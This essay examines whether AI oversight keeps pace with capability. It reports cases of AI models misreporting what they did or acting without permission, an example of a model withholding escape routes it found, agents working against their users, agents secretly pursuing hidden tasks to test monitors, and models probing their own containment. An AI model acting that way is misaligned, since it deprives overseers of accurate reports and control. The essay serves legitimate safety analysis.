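Tests of AI models' capabilities are nearing the limit of what they can measure. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. The true figure might be 17 hours or 50, so if the next model also scored "at least 16", the two results wouldn't show how much it had improved.

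Stanford HAI reports that models are also reaching the top scores within months on other tests that were meant to stay difficult for years. Some of these tests measure skills that overseers need. In one that Anthropic describes, a model has to rerun the analysis behind a published paper and confirm its results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale 15 months later. Faster progress in capability can therefore improve checking too, at least for work that somebody can rerun.

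### Is there a matching record for assurance?

To tell whether assurance is keeping pace with capability, researchers would need to measure, in a similar way for each new generation of models, how well people and their AI overseers catch faults. No one seems to have published such a series of measurements.

Developers publish figures about their oversight, but most measure how much checking they do rather than how well it works. Anthropic reports that a monitor examines every action its agents take on its most-used internal platform before the action goes ahead. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working there at any one time, and the monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions. It blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in all. These figures show that the monitor covers a great deal of activity, but not how many harmful actions it let through.

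OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token and pass concerns to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and the system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Faster alerts help only with misbehaviour that the classifiers detect.

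The share of computing power devoted to safety is also a poor measure of whether assurance is keeping pace. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its research and development computing power to safety work, and about 12 per cent of the computing power that AI used to do research. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model.

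The closest thing to a series of measurements over time is the monitoring test that METR ran in 2025 and Hall and Thompson repeated a year later. But both studies used the same collection of transcripts from older models, so they show how monitors improved but not whether they kept up with newer models.

METR has begun work that could fill this gap. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR set out to find scaling laws for automated monitors, which would describe how a monitor's effectiveness varies with factors such as capability. It also planned to track models' unintended behaviour over time. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an early experiment in which some agents secretly pursued a second task while working on their assigned one. METR measured how well monitors detected this as the relative strength of agent and monitor varied.

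Repeating such a test with every major release would be useful. An outside group would plant new faults in the newest model's work and have the newest overseer look for them, with the same share of false alarms each time. The group would keep the faults secret and report the share missed. If the share missed stayed the same while the models being checked improved, overseers would be keeping pace on those kinds of fault.

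A count of incidents can't replace this measurement. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If the next report listed 88, the increase could mean that models behaved worse, developers used more agents, or investigators got better at finding incidents.

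### Models that help to test themselves

Developers now use their most capable models to test the systems meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. Using the strongest models makes sense because they might escape where a weaker model failed.

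Engineers can reproduce and fix any escape route a model reports, whatever the model's motives. But a model that hoped to escape later would have a reason to report nothing. Developers can therefore use a model's help in finding faults without trusting it much. They need to trust it a great deal more before they treat its failure to report any as evidence of safety.

Models are also taking on other parts of the work. OpenAI expects them to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its agents also look for and repair training tasks that would reward cheating. An error in checking or repairing these tasks could affect the next model's behaviour before anyone tests it.

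Developers rely on the newest model because it is often the best tool they have. They can reduce the risk of doing so by having people rerun the analyses that a release decision depends on. Records that the tested model can't alter would let others repeat the work later.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and focused mainly on a company's internal use of its models.

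In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the idea of safety cases earlier, during training, by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

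The financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out how the process would work:

1. The training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate.
2. Another member of the team writes a dissenting report, which looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
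4. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
5. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissenting report is a sensible defence against assumptions that many studies share, because its author has to look for them. The final step is also important because it allows new evidence to overturn a safety case even after approval. But the people who write, criticise and approve the case all work for a company that falls behind its competitors when training stops. The guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the case, but the value of that check depends largely on who the auditors are and whether they can publish what they find.

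By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. It had already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Assurance changed the decision in this case because the faults appeared in the company's tests, but a model whose faults did not appear would have passed.

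### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index.

METR's earlier reviews show what outsiders can add. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was low and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked a substantial acceleration of research before full automation. Six months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

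Investigators need access to much more than a company's report. According to The Decoder, METR wants those investigating serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain the models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then, the developer may have a newer model, though it could still contain the cause of the fault.

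Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay because they would not have to negotiate access for each review, but they would not necessarily solve the problem of secrecy. If Anthropic can remove the evidence behind the evaluators' conclusions, as it did with METR's assessment, the public will have to rely on their judgement without being able to examine it.

### Would slowing down help?

Some developers think assurance will need more time than competition now allows. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta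 said AI labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

Part of this disagreement is about what holds assurance back. Some of the work takes time no matter how capable the models are, such as running experiments that last for days or having people read and discuss the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A slower schedule would give people more time for each model. But if overseers fail mainly because they aren't capable enough, a pause in capability research would also delay more capable overseers.

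A developer could avoid some of this conflict by moving resources. If Anthropic doubled safety's share of its research computing power from 6 to 12 per cent, other research would have only about 6 per cent less. The extra computing power would help with automated tests and monitoring, but it would do little for a conceptual problem that nobody yet knows how to test.

A company that slows down alone may also fall behind. Anthropic has therefore asked for a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development worldwide. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and says that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, which Anthropic said was unrelated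 to any safety incident. These cases show that companies can slow down on their own, at least briefly, but not that they would do so for as long as assurance required.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain levels of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and proof at each threshold that safeguards are adequate. The conditions for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

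The idea of a limit is not new. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested that the world might agree on a maximum yearly growth in frontier capability. The 2026 proposal adds a way to measure that capability, based on perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

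(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

For example, if a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity would mean better prediction.

Unlike METR's tasks, perplexity has no upper limit on difficulty, since a model can keep getting better at prediction long after it has passed every exam. But perplexity depends on the text used and on how a model divides text into tokens. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Two models with the same perplexity could also differ greatly in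 what they can do with tools, or in how willing they are to deceive.

The proposal gives less detail about the assurance developers would need to pass a threshold. Pachocki gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a milestone. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. One possible measure is the rate at which a monitor misses new faults that outsiders have planted in the latest model's work. Developers would still have to agree on how low that rate must be and what to do about faults that nobody knows how to plant.
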